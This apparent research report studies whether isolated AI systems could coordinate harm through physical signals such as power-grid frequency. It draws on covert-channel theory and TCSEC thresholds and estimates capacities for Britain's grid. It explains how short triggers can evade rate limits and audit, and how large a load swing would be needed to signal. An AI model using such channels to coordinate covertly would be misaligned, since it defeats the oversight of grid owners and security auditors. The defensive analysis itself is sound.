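# Can Isolated AI Systems Coordinate Harm Through Physical Signals? Channel Rates Compared With the Information Coordination Needs

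## What are physical-state channels, and why count their bits?

In a physical-state channel, one system changes a shared physical quantity and another learns something by sensing it. The quantity can be the frequency of a power grid, the temperature of a room, the length of a queue at a junction or the stock on a warehouse shelf. The two systems need no cable or radio link. Whether isolated AI systems could coordinate harm this way depends largely on how much information the channel can carry and how much the harm would require.

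Take two controllers on one electricity network. One runs a data centre and can raise or lower the power its computers draw. The other belongs to a different owner, runs a large battery a few hundred kilometres away, and reads the grid's frequency to decide when to charge. No data link joins them. But the generators on an alternating-current network turn in step, and when demand outruns supply they all slow down slightly. If the data centre adds load, the frequency at the battery dips by some very small amount, and the battery's controller can in principle notice. (PhyCo, a study of communication through the grid, deals with a path of this kind.)

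Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, supplied the vocabulary for such a case. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) splits a communication system into parts that fit the example well. The sender is the data centre's controller together with the load it commands, the channel is the network, and the receiver is the battery's controller with its frequency meter. Noise is everything unpredictable that disturbs the reading on the way, such as other customers' kettles and steelworks, or clouds over solar farms. Shannon distinguished noise from distortion, which alters every signal in the same fixed way and which a receiver can in principle undo. The inertia of heavy generators, which smooths out quick changes, is closer to distortion.

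A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one plan out of eight takes three bits, and choosing one out of 1,024 takes ten.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the program might leak the data. It could write a file or send a message, but it could also encode information in the bill, which the program's owner has to see. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

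The last item on Lampson's list is an early version of the grid example. A program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and a second program can detect the resulting changes in speed. Lampson reserved the name "covert channel" for paths like this one, which nobody intended for communication. Later security writers widened the term to its usual current meaning, any communication path that a system's security policy does not permit. By this definition, a physical-state channel is covert only where a policy forbids it. Power stations, for example, are permitted to respond to a shared physical state by raising their output when the grid's frequency falls.

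Lampson also pointed out that a program can send information reliably through the load channel however small its effect on the machine, as long as the effect is not zero, though the rate may be very low. Blocking the channel completely is demanding, he argued, because the operating system would have to control everything the program does to the shared machine, for example by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. He suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

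If any non-zero effect counts as a channel, channels exist almost everywhere, so knowing that one exists is of little use. Counting bits gives a rate that engineers can compare with a limit, and the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* later set such limits. Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *Leakproofing the Singularity* brought confinement and covert channels into the literature on AI containment, with a sealed-off AI in place of Lampson's untrusted program.

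### Influence, traces and signals

Two systems on the same grid constantly affect each other without communicating, so "signal" needs a careful definition.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment instead of direct messages, which places it between influence and message. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to explain how termites build. *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, recounts that he was puzzled because each insect seems to work alone while the colony's work looks coordinated. Grassé's answer was that termites coordinate through the nest. When one worker deposits building material, it changes the local structure, and the changed structure prompts the next action by the same termite or another.

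A trace can prompt a response even if nobody meant it as a message. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe Smith's 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, each finished stage prompting the next. Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The wasp built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first, because the hole resembled the condition that normally starts construction.

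In *Introduction to stigmergy*, Holland and Melhuish also describe a weaker case called passive stigmergy, in which earlier actions change the outcome of a later action without changing the choice behind it. For example, ruts left by earlier cars on a muddy track can pull a driver's wheels away from the direction the driver steers. Much of what one grid user does to another is similar, as when a voltage sag makes a motor run a little slower.

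Holland and Melhuish also require that a trace last long enough to affect later behaviour, which in their view largely rules out air, water and other fast-changing surroundings. By that test, a warehouse is a good medium because a moved pallet stays put until something moves it again. Grid frequency is a poor one because automatic controls correct deviations, though it can still carry a signal to a receiver that is measuring it at the time.

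For a trace and a response to count as deliberate signalling, the sender's action must depend on something the receiver does not already know, such as a date or a choice between plans, and the sender must act that way because the receiver will read the trace. If the data centre starts a large computing job, the frequency dips and the battery discharges, that is ordinary influence. The same dip is a signal if the controller timed the job to mark the moment for some agreed action. A frequency record alone may not distinguish the two cases. Simultaneous action does not prove communication either. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) describes a possible future in which hundreds of AI agents respond to the same signal at once and produce a local price anomaly that no single decision caused.

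Capacity calculations measure how much the receiver's reading depends on the sender's choice, regardless of intention. This dependence can vanish even when the sender's physical influence is total. Millen showed this in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) with a two-state toy machine that flips whenever any user gives it an input. One user looks at the state to learn what a second user did, while a third user is also flipping it. If the observer knows the third user's inputs, each look can yield one full bit. If the third user is equally likely to have flipped the machine an odd or an even number of times, and the observer doesn't know which, each look yields nothing, even though the second user's physical effect on the machine is the same in both cases.

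Millen's example also shows why relying on noise for protection is risky. Other users' activity is noise only to a receiver that cannot predict it. A controller that can forecast everyone else's demand well faces less noise than its frequency meter alone would suggest.

### From hertz to bits

Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity, the highest long-run rate at which information can cross the channel with errors as rare as one likes. The formula gives C in bits per second, and multiplying by 3,600 converts it to bits per hour. W is the range of frequencies, in hertz, that the sender and receiver can use. Engineers call this range the bandwidth, although older security standards use that word for a rate in bits. S is the average power of the deliberate change when it reaches the receiver, and N is the average power of the background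 variation in the same frequency range. S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The logarithm is to base 2, so it rises by one each time the quantity inside it doubles.

On a grid, W describes how quickly the sender can vary the mains frequency in a way the receiver can follow, not the 50 or 60 hertz of the mains itself. If W is 0.1 hertz, the fastest useful variation takes ten seconds. With a signal as strong as the noise, S/N is 1, log₂(2) is 1, and the capacity is 0.1 bits per second, or 360 bits per hour. With a signal that has a hundredth of the noise's power, log₂(1.01) is about 0.0144, and the capacity falls to about 5 bits per hour. The table extends this illustrative calculation in both directions.

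| Signal-to-noise ratio (W = 0.1 Hz) | Capacity, bits per hour (illustrative) | Average time per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2,400 | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 | 360 | 10 seconds |
| 0.01 | about 5 | 12 minutes |
| 0.0001 | about 0.05 | 19 hours |

Raising signal power from the noise level to a hundred times that level multiplies the rate by less than seven. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity is almost proportional to signal power, so each hundredfold loss of power cuts the rate nearly a hundredfold. A small device on a large grid is in this range, at the bottom of the table.

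All four rows have the same bandwidth in hertz, but their rates in bits differ because noise determines how much information each reading carries. A band of W hertz allows 2W independent readings per second, so 0.1 hertz gives 720 readings an hour whatever the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, each reading carries half a bit. At 0.01, it carries about 0.007 bits, so the receiver needs about 140 readings to gain one bit. Shannon explained that two signals that differ only slightly become distinguishable if the difference persists, because each reading adds a little statistical evidence.

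The formula can overestimate or underestimate the rate that senders could achieve. It gives a ceiling, as Weisstein stresses in *Shannon-Hartley Theorem*, and a real scheme may fall well below it. Senders approach the ceiling only by spreading long messages over long stretches of time, so a short message does worse. At a ratio of 0.01, a simple illustrative calculation gives about 80 minutes for a single yes-or-no signal with one error in a thousand, compared with the table's 12 minutes per bit. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally strong at every frequency in the band and has no pattern. Shannon proved that this is the worst noise a communicator can face for a given total power. Real background variation has daily rhythms and quiet frequencies, so the true capacity can exceed what the formula gives for the same total noise.

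### Supply and demand

This report compares supply, the number of bits per hour that a physical-state channel can carry, with demand, the number of bits that a given piece of coordination needs before its deadline. If supply multiplied by the available time is less than demand, the coordination cannot go through that channel. Coordination may still fail when the channel can carry enough bits, for the reasons just given and because the systems also have to agree on what the signals mean.

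The number of bits that systems must exchange varies enormously with the kind of coordination. A synchronized trigger is a signal for systems to act at the same time on a plan they already have. Almost all the information is in the plan, so the trigger may be only a bit or a few bits, sent in one direction. Joint planning is a continuing exchange in which systems choose, divide and revise their actions together. Information must flow both ways, so each system must be able both to change the shared quantity and to sense it. Every unexpected event adds to the number of bits they need to exchange.

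Five bits per hour is about 120 bits a day, which is more than enough for a trigger. But a single page of English, at roughly 3,000 characters and very good compression to one bit per character, would take more than three weeks to send at that rate. At 360 bits per hour, it would take a little over eight hours. These figures are illustrative, and machines that share a compact code could say the same thing in fewer bits. The same channel can therefore be dangerous for triggers and close to useless for planning, so a single verdict on "coordination" would be wrong about one of them.

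### Where AI already controls physical processes

A sender needs some authority over a physical quantity. Software that issues commands directly controls the timing of changes, but when it only recommends them, a person decides whether and when to make them, and that person's delays and refusals act as noise. A receiver needs only a sensor reading, so a forecasting tool that cannot send signals might still receive them.

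Much of the AI used on electricity grids still only advises people. The UK government expects AI to strengthen human decision-making in the near term, and gives an illustrative future example of a battery that decides for itself when to charge, based on prices, local conditions and grid frequency. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that they don't use it more widely because nobody can audit its outputs. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, which would also make it harder to look for a signal afterwards.

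Direct control is well established at the edges of the grid. The energy-software company Kraken says in *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) that it manages more than 5.7 gigawatts of capacity in real time, including 2.5 gigawatts of household devices such as electric cars and heat pumps. In China, an AI platform launched in July 2026 handles forecasting, dispatch and trading for a 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan, according to Wang's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). Wang does not say whether staff approve each dispatch.

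The data centre in the opening example also has a real counterpart. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes five days in December 2025 when software managed the power of 96 Nvidia processors in London through more than 200 simulated grid events. The software cut demand by up to 40%, and in one simulated emergency it cut 30% in about 30 seconds. A cluster that size draws perhaps one or two hundred kilowatts from a national system of tens of gigawatts, so its effect on the grid's frequency would be tiny. The trial's partners describe it as the blueprint for a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia.

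Cooling moved from AI advice to AI control earlier. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how Google began in 2016 with recommendations that people carried out, then let the system run the cooling directly. Cooling Post reported that a local control system verifies each action and that operators can leave AI mode at any time. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that data centres are increasingly using AI for cooling, though the savings they report are hard to compare. NTT Data and Daikin are testing an autonomous air-conditioning controller at a working data centre until March 2027, according to the trade site Refindustry.

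These systems are mostly narrow optimizers with no evident capacity to form a plan, let alone share one. They show which physical controls software already operates, and a more capable system deployed in their place would have the same controls.

Roads and warehouses have the same split. Google's Green Light project suggests traffic-signal timings that city engineers accept or reject, while older adaptive systems such as SCOOT use conventional optimization to change the timings automatically. Retailers' replenishment software commonly places routine orders within limits that staff set, without a person approving each one.

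## How much covert leakage did trusted-computing standards accept?

Lampson advised accepting some leakage and bounding it, but did not say where the bound should lie. The US Department of Defense gave numbers in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), published in August 1983 and adopted, with a few changes, as a department standard in December 1985. These numbers are an obvious yardstick for physical-state channels, but the department chose them with a different danger in mind, so its reasons matter as much as the figures.

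Under the TCSEC, evaluators graded computer products by how far an agency could trust them with classified data. The Defense Department wanted to tell manufacturers which security features to build, "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data", and to give its own agencies a scale to use when judging and buying the products. The hard case was a multilevel system, a single computer that holds information at several classifications and serves users with different clearances.

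Grades ran from D, the lowest, to A1. From grade B2 upward, a developer had to search for covert channels and work out the maximum rate of each. At B2 the search covered storage channels, in which one program changes something stored and another reads it. From B3 it also covered timing channels, in which one program's use of the machine alters another's response times. Warehouse stock is closer to a storage channel and power grid load is closer to a timing channel, although the department did not have these uses in mind.

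### Three thresholds

The numbers come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the TCSEC. They are advice to developers, not limits that a system must meet to pass.

A rate above 100 bits per second, or 360,000 bits per hour, counts as "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device's normal output.

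Covert channels slower than 1 bit per second, or 3,600 bits per hour, are acceptable in most settings because every multilevel computer has some slow channels deep in its design, and slowing them further tends to slow the machine for its legitimate users.

The lowest threshold is 0.1 bits per second, or 360 bits per hour. If a channel is faster than this, the trusted part of the system should, wherever possible, be able to audit its use. Auditing means logging the relevant events so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it. Unlike the alternative remedy, it did not hurt performance.

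These reasons are all based on a terminal's speed or on what it would take to stop the leak, not on the size of the secret or what someone could do with it. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledges that the values 0.1 and 1 were "not justified based on any specific policy". The Center, which ran the evaluations, also recast the guideline as a rule with two adjustable limits and let evaluators ignore any channel below the lower one.

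Under that rule, the illustrative grid channel is exactly at the lower limit of 360 bits per hour when its signal is as strong as the noise. When the signal has a hundredth of the noise power, the channel carries about 5 bits per hour, and the rule would not have required anyone to consider it.

### How evaluators computed a maximum rate

The limits apply to a channel's maximum rate, and the Center's rules for calculating that rate favoured the sender. The developer assumed that no other program was running to disturb or delay the signal. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by as much as 75%, but the cut depends on how busy the machine is, so a defender cannot rely on it. The developer also assumed that synchronization did not reduce the rate. A sender and receiver must agree on when each symbol begins, but they arrange this privately, so an evaluator cannot predict how much it slows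 them.

The Center took its method for calculating capacity from a 1989 paper by Millen. If N(t) different messages fit into a time t, the capacity is the value that log₂N(t)/t approaches as t grows. For example, a channel with two symbols that each take half a second can carry two symbols per second. The number of possible messages therefore quadruples each second, and the capacity is 2 bits per second, or 7,200 bits per hour.

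In a real computer, a symbol's duration often depends on the symbol before it. A channel with two symbols then has four durations. Call them a and d when the sender repeats the last symbol, and b and c when it switches. The number of messages grows roughly as x^t, where x is the largest solution of

(1 − x^−a)(1 − x^−d) = x^−(b+c)

and the capacity is log₂ x. When all four durations are equal, this gives one bit per duration, as it should.

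The Center put measured operation times into this equation for Secure Xenix, a hardened variant of Unix, on an IBM PS/2. A channel through a shared table of files had a modelled capacity of 47.63 bits per second, or about 171,000 bits per hour. The guide lists 0.512 bits per second for a channel through a shared directory, or about 1,800 per hour, but its printed solution for x gives 0.744, or about 2,700 per hour. Either rate was low enough to be acceptable but high enough to call for auditing.

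The no-noise assumption does not work for a power grid or room temperature. A table in a computer is either full or not, so even a perfect reading yields only one bit, but grid frequency can take any value, and in Shannon's formula the capacity grows without limit as the noise N approaches zero. An estimate for a physical-state channel therefore has to include noise. The nearest equivalent of the Center's rule is to assume the quietest background that the two systems could plausibly encounter. A rate measured in average conditions would understate the possible leakage and make the channel look safer against the TCSEC limits than it is.

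The Center suggested adding up the rates of channels that run in parallel, although the TCSEC did not require this. The suggestion matters more for physical channels than it did for computers, because two systems in one building may share its heat, power supply and lifts. For example, ten channels of 300 bits per hour would each fall below the audit threshold, but together they would carry 3,000 bits per hour.

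The other remark concerns transient channels, which pass a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist. Capacity normally describes only channels that can run indefinitely, but the Center still treated a transient channel as a concern if it could leak a large volume of data before it closed. To cover a synchronized trigger, that exception would have to include small volumes too.

### Satellite images and session keys

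The Center's main objection to fixed limits was that the danger depends on the job the computer does. It worked through two cases.

In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would take roughly 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it could leak at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would very probably notice a channel that ran for that long. The Center judged the threat negligible and was willing to ignore channels of 10,000 bits per second or even faster.

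This argument works only if the images are about equally valuable. A program that could pick out the one image that mattered could send it through the channel in three and a half minutes. The Center acknowledged that information about where the images came from might be more secret than the images themselves, and might need separate handling by trusted software.

The second case is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for a login session of about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, so it is exposed for most of the session. An auditor reading the logs later might well miss such a short transmission. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, or 7.2 bits per hour, so that leaking a key would take at least eight hours.

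Even a limit of 7.2 bits per hour looks too high for this purpose. After five hours the receiver would have 36 of the key's 64 bits. The missing 28 bits allow about 270 million candidate keys, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. To protect the key for a full session, a limit would have to leave far more of it unknown at the end.

The two limits differ by a factor of five million because of the secrets they protect, not the channels. For the key, the Center divided the number of leaked bits that would do harm by the time within which they would do it. This calculation uses the supply and demand from the previous section, but works backwards from demand to find a safe rate. It is the most useful part of the guide for studying coordination, because it works for any message whose length and deadline someone can estimate.

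### A channel with no capacity that still delivers

Even a carefully chosen limit on capacity can fail. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed this with an error-free channel that keeps slowing down. Each use carries one bit. The first use takes one clock tick, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before, so n bits cross in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is exactly zero even though bits keep crossing.

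The channel nevertheless delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks. For a short message, Moskowitz and Kang asked, "who cares what the capacity is?" If a tick is one minute (an illustrative choice), 4 bits take 15 minutes, 10 bits take about 17 hours and 20 bits take almost two years. The channel would be far too slow for copying files but fast enough for choosing one plan out of 16.

In their other example, a channel passes 100 bits without error in its first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but it could have leaked the Center's 64-bit key in that first tick.

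Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion, which limits the leaking of a message of n bits within a time t at a given fidelity. Fidelity matters because a short message may become harmless once enough of it is garbled. Time matters because a 10-bit leak may be tolerable over a week but not in a second. They meant designers to use the criterion alongside capacity and tighten it for more sensitive information, but they did not set values for message length, time or fidelity.

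The grid example shows how a small message criterion can rule out a channel that a rate limit allows. The channel carries about 5 bits per hour, which is below even the limit that the Center suggested for keys. But it can send a reliable yes-or-no signal in about 80 minutes, so it easily fails a small message criterion of one bit in one day at 99.9% fidelity.

Moskowitz and Kang also objected to the TCSEC's use of "bandwidth" to mean capacity, because in Shannon's formula bandwidth is only one of the factors that determine capacity.

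### What became of the numbers

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the TCSEC, still provides for limits on covert channels but no longer gives figures for them. Under Common Criteria (2022), the writer of a security specification can require a product to keep certain "illicit information flows", the scheme's name for covert channels, below a maximum capacity that the writer chooses. The writer can also require the product to eliminate some or all illicit flows, or to monitor those above a chosen capacity. This edition is still in use, and its maintainers published corrections to it in 2025.

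US government guidance also sets no numerical limit on covert channels. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the US standards institute. Under its control SC-31, an organization looks for covert channels and estimates the maximum rate of each. An optional addition is to reduce that rate to "organization-defined values". The old TCSEC figures therefore have no direct replacement in either successor.

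Leaving the number blank follows from the Center's own argument. If 36 million bits per hour is tolerable for crop images but only 7.2 for session keys, any single limit will be wrong for somebody. The drawback is that someone has to fill in the blank. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a reference page on the control, shows that SC-31 is in none of the baselines, the sets of controls that organizations start from. That includes the three baselines for operational technology, which covers industrial control equipment. A power company that follows its baseline and adds nothing will therefore never carry out the analysis.

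Another optional part of SC-31 suits physical channels better than the 1993 method does. Under it, the organization measures a channel's rate where the system operates, because the result may differ significantly from a laboratory figure. In a warehouse or on a grid, background activity largely determines the rate.

### Leaking a secret and coordinating an action

The table gives the time needed to send two example messages, a single bit and a 3,000-bit page of English, at each of the TCSEC figures and the Center's two suggestions. The times are averages at the full rate and exclude the extra time a short message needs to arrive reliably.

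| Rate, bits per second | Bits per hour | Role in the TCSEC or the 1993 guide | Time for one bit | Time for a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36,000,000 | Tolerable for satellite images | 0.0001 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 100 | 360,000 | "High" above this rate | 0.01 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1 | 3,600 | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 1 second | 50 minutes |
| 0.1 | 360 | Auditable where possible above this rate | 10 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
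| 0.002 | 7.2 | Suggested for 64-bit keys | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 17 days |

A one-bit trigger gets through at every rate in the table. By the Center's own division, a limit would have to be 0.125 bits per hour to stop one bit from crossing in eight hours, nearly 60 times lower than the limit for keys. Even that limit would only constrain the average rate, which Moskowitz and Kang's examples show is the wrong thing to constrain. The small message criterion is therefore the right test for triggers, and the TCSEC thresholds are nearly irrelevant to them.

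The mismatch arises because harm grows differently when a channel leaks data than when it carries a trigger. When a program leaks images, each extra image does some extra damage, so slowing the leak reduces the damage roughly in proportion. Leaking one bit of a 64-bit key only halves the search for the rest. With a trigger, the first bit can set off an entire plan that the systems already hold, and later bits may add no further harm. A leaked secret also needs to reach only one receiver, whereas a change in grid frequency reaches every meter on the network, so one bit could set off many systems with no extra effort from the sender.

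The 1993 guide contains a case that resembles a command. Gligor, its primary author, described an accounts-payable program containing a Trojan horse, or hidden malicious code. An untrusted user sends the Trojan horse input through a covert channel, and the program prints cheques that nobody should have approved. No secrets leak, but the receiver's actions cause harm, and a short message might be enough to trigger them. Gligor used the case to argue that covert channels threaten a system's integrity as well as its secrecy. But both of the guide's worked limits are for secrets, so it gives no rate for commands.

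The old threat model fits other parts of the AI case fairly well. Proctor and Neumann's *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) describes an attack with two Trojan horses. One sends secret data through a covert channel, and the other reconstructs it for a user without clearance. Both programs are hostile and share a code from the start. Analysts assumed this cooperation when they computed a channel's maximum rate. It is unknown whether two AI systems from different developers would cooperate or interpret a signal the same way. A rate that assumes they would is therefore an upper limit, and their actual rate may be far lower.

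The two Trojan horses also had an advantage that isolated AI systems lack. Information in a multilevel computer may legitimately flow from less secret levels to more secret ones, and Moskowitz and Kang pointed out that every multilevel system needs this flow. The receiver could therefore reply through permitted paths, and only the leak itself had to go through the covert channel. Two controllers that share only a power grid would have to send messages in both directions through the grid. This would make joint planning slower than a leak of the same number of bits, though it makes little difference to a one-way trigger.

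Responsibility is the part of the TCSEC that carries over least well. The standard assumes one computer, one security policy and a trusted part of the system that can keep a log. In the grid example, the data centre and the battery have different owners. No policy forbids the data centre to vary its load or the battery to read the frequency, so the path between them may not count as covert. The department could tolerate 3,600 bits per hour partly because administrators could audit what they did not block. On a shared grid, each owner sees only its own side, so someone would have to decide who should look at both before the channel could be audited.

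The old thresholds are still informative for joint planning because a plan, like a large secret, takes many bits. A channel at the limit of 3,600 bits per hour could carry almost 29 pages a day, enough for a good deal of discussion. At 360 bits per hour, it could carry about three pages a day, shared between the two directions. At 7.2 bits per hour, two systems writing in plain English would exchange less than two pages a month. BitWhisper, a 2015 demonstration of heat signalling between neighbouring computers, reached about 8 bits per hour, which would have slightly exceeded the Center's limit for session keys.

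## How many bits per hour can the electricity grid carry?

The grid rates so far were calculated from illustrative signal-to-noise ratios. Realistic ratios depend on how much a deliberate one-megawatt change moves the grid and how much the grid moves without it.

A rough, illustrative calculation for Great Britain suggests that a load swinging by 10 megawatts either way could send at most about 70 bits per hour through the grid's frequency. The limit would be less than one bit per hour for a 1-megawatt swing and about 1,400 for a 100-megawatt swing. Inside one building or a small private network, researchers report rates hundreds or thousands of times higher, because far fewer other users interfere with the signal.

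### What a change in load moves

A data centre that raises its demand changes the frequency of the whole network, the voltage nearby, and the flow of power on the lines that feed it.

Power lines store almost no energy, so extra demand initially draws on the energy of the spinning generators, which is why the frequency falls. Douglass, Heussen and colleagues (2015), in *System Frequency as Information Carrier in AC Power Systems*, use the standard relation, known as the swing equation. In megawatts, it reads

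rate of change of frequency = f₀ × (P_g − P_l) / 2E

Here f₀ is the normal frequency (50 or 60 hertz), P_g is generation, P_l is load, and E is the energy stored in the network's rotating machines. *Active and Localized Measurement of Grid Inertia* (Enas and von Meier, 2025) puts E at roughly 100 to 350 gigawatt-seconds in Britain. If E is 200 gigawatt-seconds, one extra megawatt of demand lowers the frequency by about an eighth of a millihertz (mHz, a thousandth of a hertz) in the first second.

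Within seconds to minutes, generators automatically raise their output in proportion to the fall in frequency. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly below normal until a slower control loop restores it. Even a permanent rise in load therefore causes only a temporary dip in frequency, so a sender must keep changing its load to keep signalling.

The dip reaches the whole network because the generators behave like weights joined by springs. When one falls behind its neighbours, it receives power from them, which pulls it back into step. *Open data base analysis of scaling and spatio-temporal properties of power grid* (Rydin Gorjão, Jumar and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly changes spread, using synchronized recordings from six places between Lisbon and Istanbul. From one second to the next, the frequency changes in Istanbul were unrelated to those in Karlsruhe, in south-west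 Germany. Over ten seconds or so, the fluctuations at all the sites looked nearly the same. A site 100 km from Karlsruhe took about 0.5 to 1 second to match it, and a site 1,000 km away took 3 to 5 seconds. One movement common to all the sites accounted for 99.2% of the variation.

A change that lasts several seconds therefore reaches a whole continent, while a much quicker one fades with distance. For a distant receiver, this limits the bandwidth W in Shannon's formula to a few tenths of a hertz.

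Voltage behaves differently because it depends on the current in particular wires. When a large motor starts, the extra current lowers the voltage along the cable that supplies it, and the lights dim for neighbours on the same cable. Further upstream, the wires are heavier, so the same current changes the voltage less. Substation equipment also holds the voltage near its target. A voltage signal can therefore be strong within a street or an industrial estate but undetectable in the next city.

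Line flows fall between the two. The extra power that the data centre draws divides among the available routes according to their electrical resistance to alternating current. A meter on one of those routes measures that route's share, but a meter on an unrelated line measures almost none of the extra power, even if that line is close by.

### How much the frequency moves anyway

Rydin Gorjão and colleagues recorded frequency in twelve separate grids between 2017 and 2020. The table gives their measured figures for six of them. Kurtosis describes how often extreme values occur, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

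| Grid | Standard deviation of frequency, mHz | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 17.8 | 2.4 |
| Continental Europe | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Nordic countries | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| Iceland | 55.8 | 7.0 |
| Great Britain | 62.3 | 2.4 |
| Faroe Islands | 133.2 | 2.4 |

Britain is noisy for its size, which Rydin Gorjão and colleagues attribute to rules that let the frequency wander further than on the continent.

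British frequency values have thinner tails than a bell curve, but their changes from one second to the next have very heavy tails, as do those in Texas, South Africa and all the islands in the study. Sudden jumps are therefore much more common than a bell curve would predict. They don't necessarily reduce capacity, because bell-shaped noise reduces it the most for a given total power. But they would cause false alarms in a simple receiver that waits for one unusual dip, so heavy tails matter more for a short trigger than for a long message.

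Some of the noise occurs at regular times. Schäfer, Beck and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Gaussian Power Grid Frequency Fluctuations Characterized by Lévy-stable Laws and Superstatistics*, found that large disturbances often occur at the 15-minute boundaries between electricity trading intervals. Power stations change their output almost at once when a new interval starts, and the grid takes time to settle. The pattern is especially clear in Britain and continental Europe. Celi Cortés cites a 2020 report by Europe's grid operators, which found that regular deviations of more than 75 mHz had become more frequent. For comparison, a 10-megawatt swing in Britain moves the frequency by about 1 mHz.

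A receiver with a clock can predict when these disturbances will come, though not their exact size. It could allow for them or wait until they pass, so they reduce capacity less than their size suggests.

Larger grids tend to have less frequency noise. If N similar customers fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation grows as √N, while the energy stored in the grid's machines grows as N, so frequency noise should shrink as 1/√N. Rydin Gorjão and colleagues, using population as a stand-in for N, found that the noise roughly followed this rule but levelled off in the largest grids.

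A sender of fixed size has a worse channel on a larger grid, even though larger grids are quieter. The sender's effect on frequency shrinks as 1/N, where N is the size of the grid, so its signal power falls as 1/N², while the noise power falls only as 1/N. A grid ten times larger therefore gives a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the largest grids, where the noise has stopped falling, the ratio drops faster. A 1-megawatt battery that could matter on the Faroe Islands could be close to irrelevant on the European mainland.

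### An estimate for Great Britain

Britain is a convenient case because a company, Reactive Technologies, deliberately disturbs its grid to measure how much rotating energy the grid has. The company uses an ultracapacitor, a device that charges and discharges very quickly. NESO, the national system operator, compares the method to sonar in *'Sonar of the power grid'*. According to Enas and von Meier, the device produces a 5-megawatt sine wave, and 40 measuring units around the country record the response, a frequency change of less than 1 mHz. *Measuring grid inertia* (2021), a blog post by the consultancy Watt-Logic, gives a change of about 0.5 mHz for a power change of less than 10 megawatts.

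The swing equation is consistent with both. For a 5-megawatt wave that repeats every five seconds, it predicts a ripple of 0.3 mHz if E is 350 gigawatt-seconds and 1 mHz if E is 100. The estimate here uses 0.5 mHz, or 10,000 megawatts per hertz. That figure applies only to ripples of about this speed. A slower ripple moves the frequency further because the shortage has more time to build up, until the ripple is slow enough for the automatic controls to counteract it.

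The noise needs more care. Most of Britain's 62 mHz is slow drift over minutes and hours, and a receiver looking for five-second ripples can filter that out. Schäfer and colleagues found that the correlation between one frequency reading and later ones decays exponentially over the first few minutes, as it does in a well-known random process named after Ornstein and Uhlenbeck. In that process, the noise power between two frequencies f₁ and f₂ is approximately

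N = σ² / (π²τ) × (1/f₁ − 1/f₂)

where σ is the total standard deviation and τ is the time over which the correlation decays. With a σ of 62 mHz, an assumed τ of five minutes, and a band from 0.15 to 0.25 hertz, N is about 3.5 square millihertz. That is a standard deviation of 1.9 mHz, and less than a thousandth of the total noise power.

A 10-megawatt swing produces a 1 mHz ripple, with an average power of 0.5 square millihertz. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.14. The table gives the results for three swing sizes.

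| Swing either way | Ripple in frequency | Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity, bits per hour (illustrative) | Time for one reliable yes-or-no signal (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.1 mHz | 0.0014 | about 0.7 | about 9 hours |
| 10 MW | 1 mHz | 0.14 | about 70 | about 6 minutes |
| 100 MW | 10 mHz | 14 | about 1,400 | seconds |

The figures in the last column are for an error rate of one in a thousand and a receiver that knows when to look. A receiver that has to watch all the time must also avoid false alarms, so it would need a stronger or longer signal.

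Between the first two rows, ten times the power gives about a hundred times the rate. The ripple is proportional to the megawatts, and signal power is proportional to the square of the ripple. When S/N is small, log₂(1 + S/N) is close to 1.44 × S/N, so the capacity is about

C ≈ 1.44 × W × S/N

and grows with the square of the megawatts. Once the signal is stronger than the noise, the next tenfold increase in power multiplies the rate by only 20. On these figures, the channel reaches 360 bits per hour, the old threshold for auditing, at a swing of about 26 megawatts.

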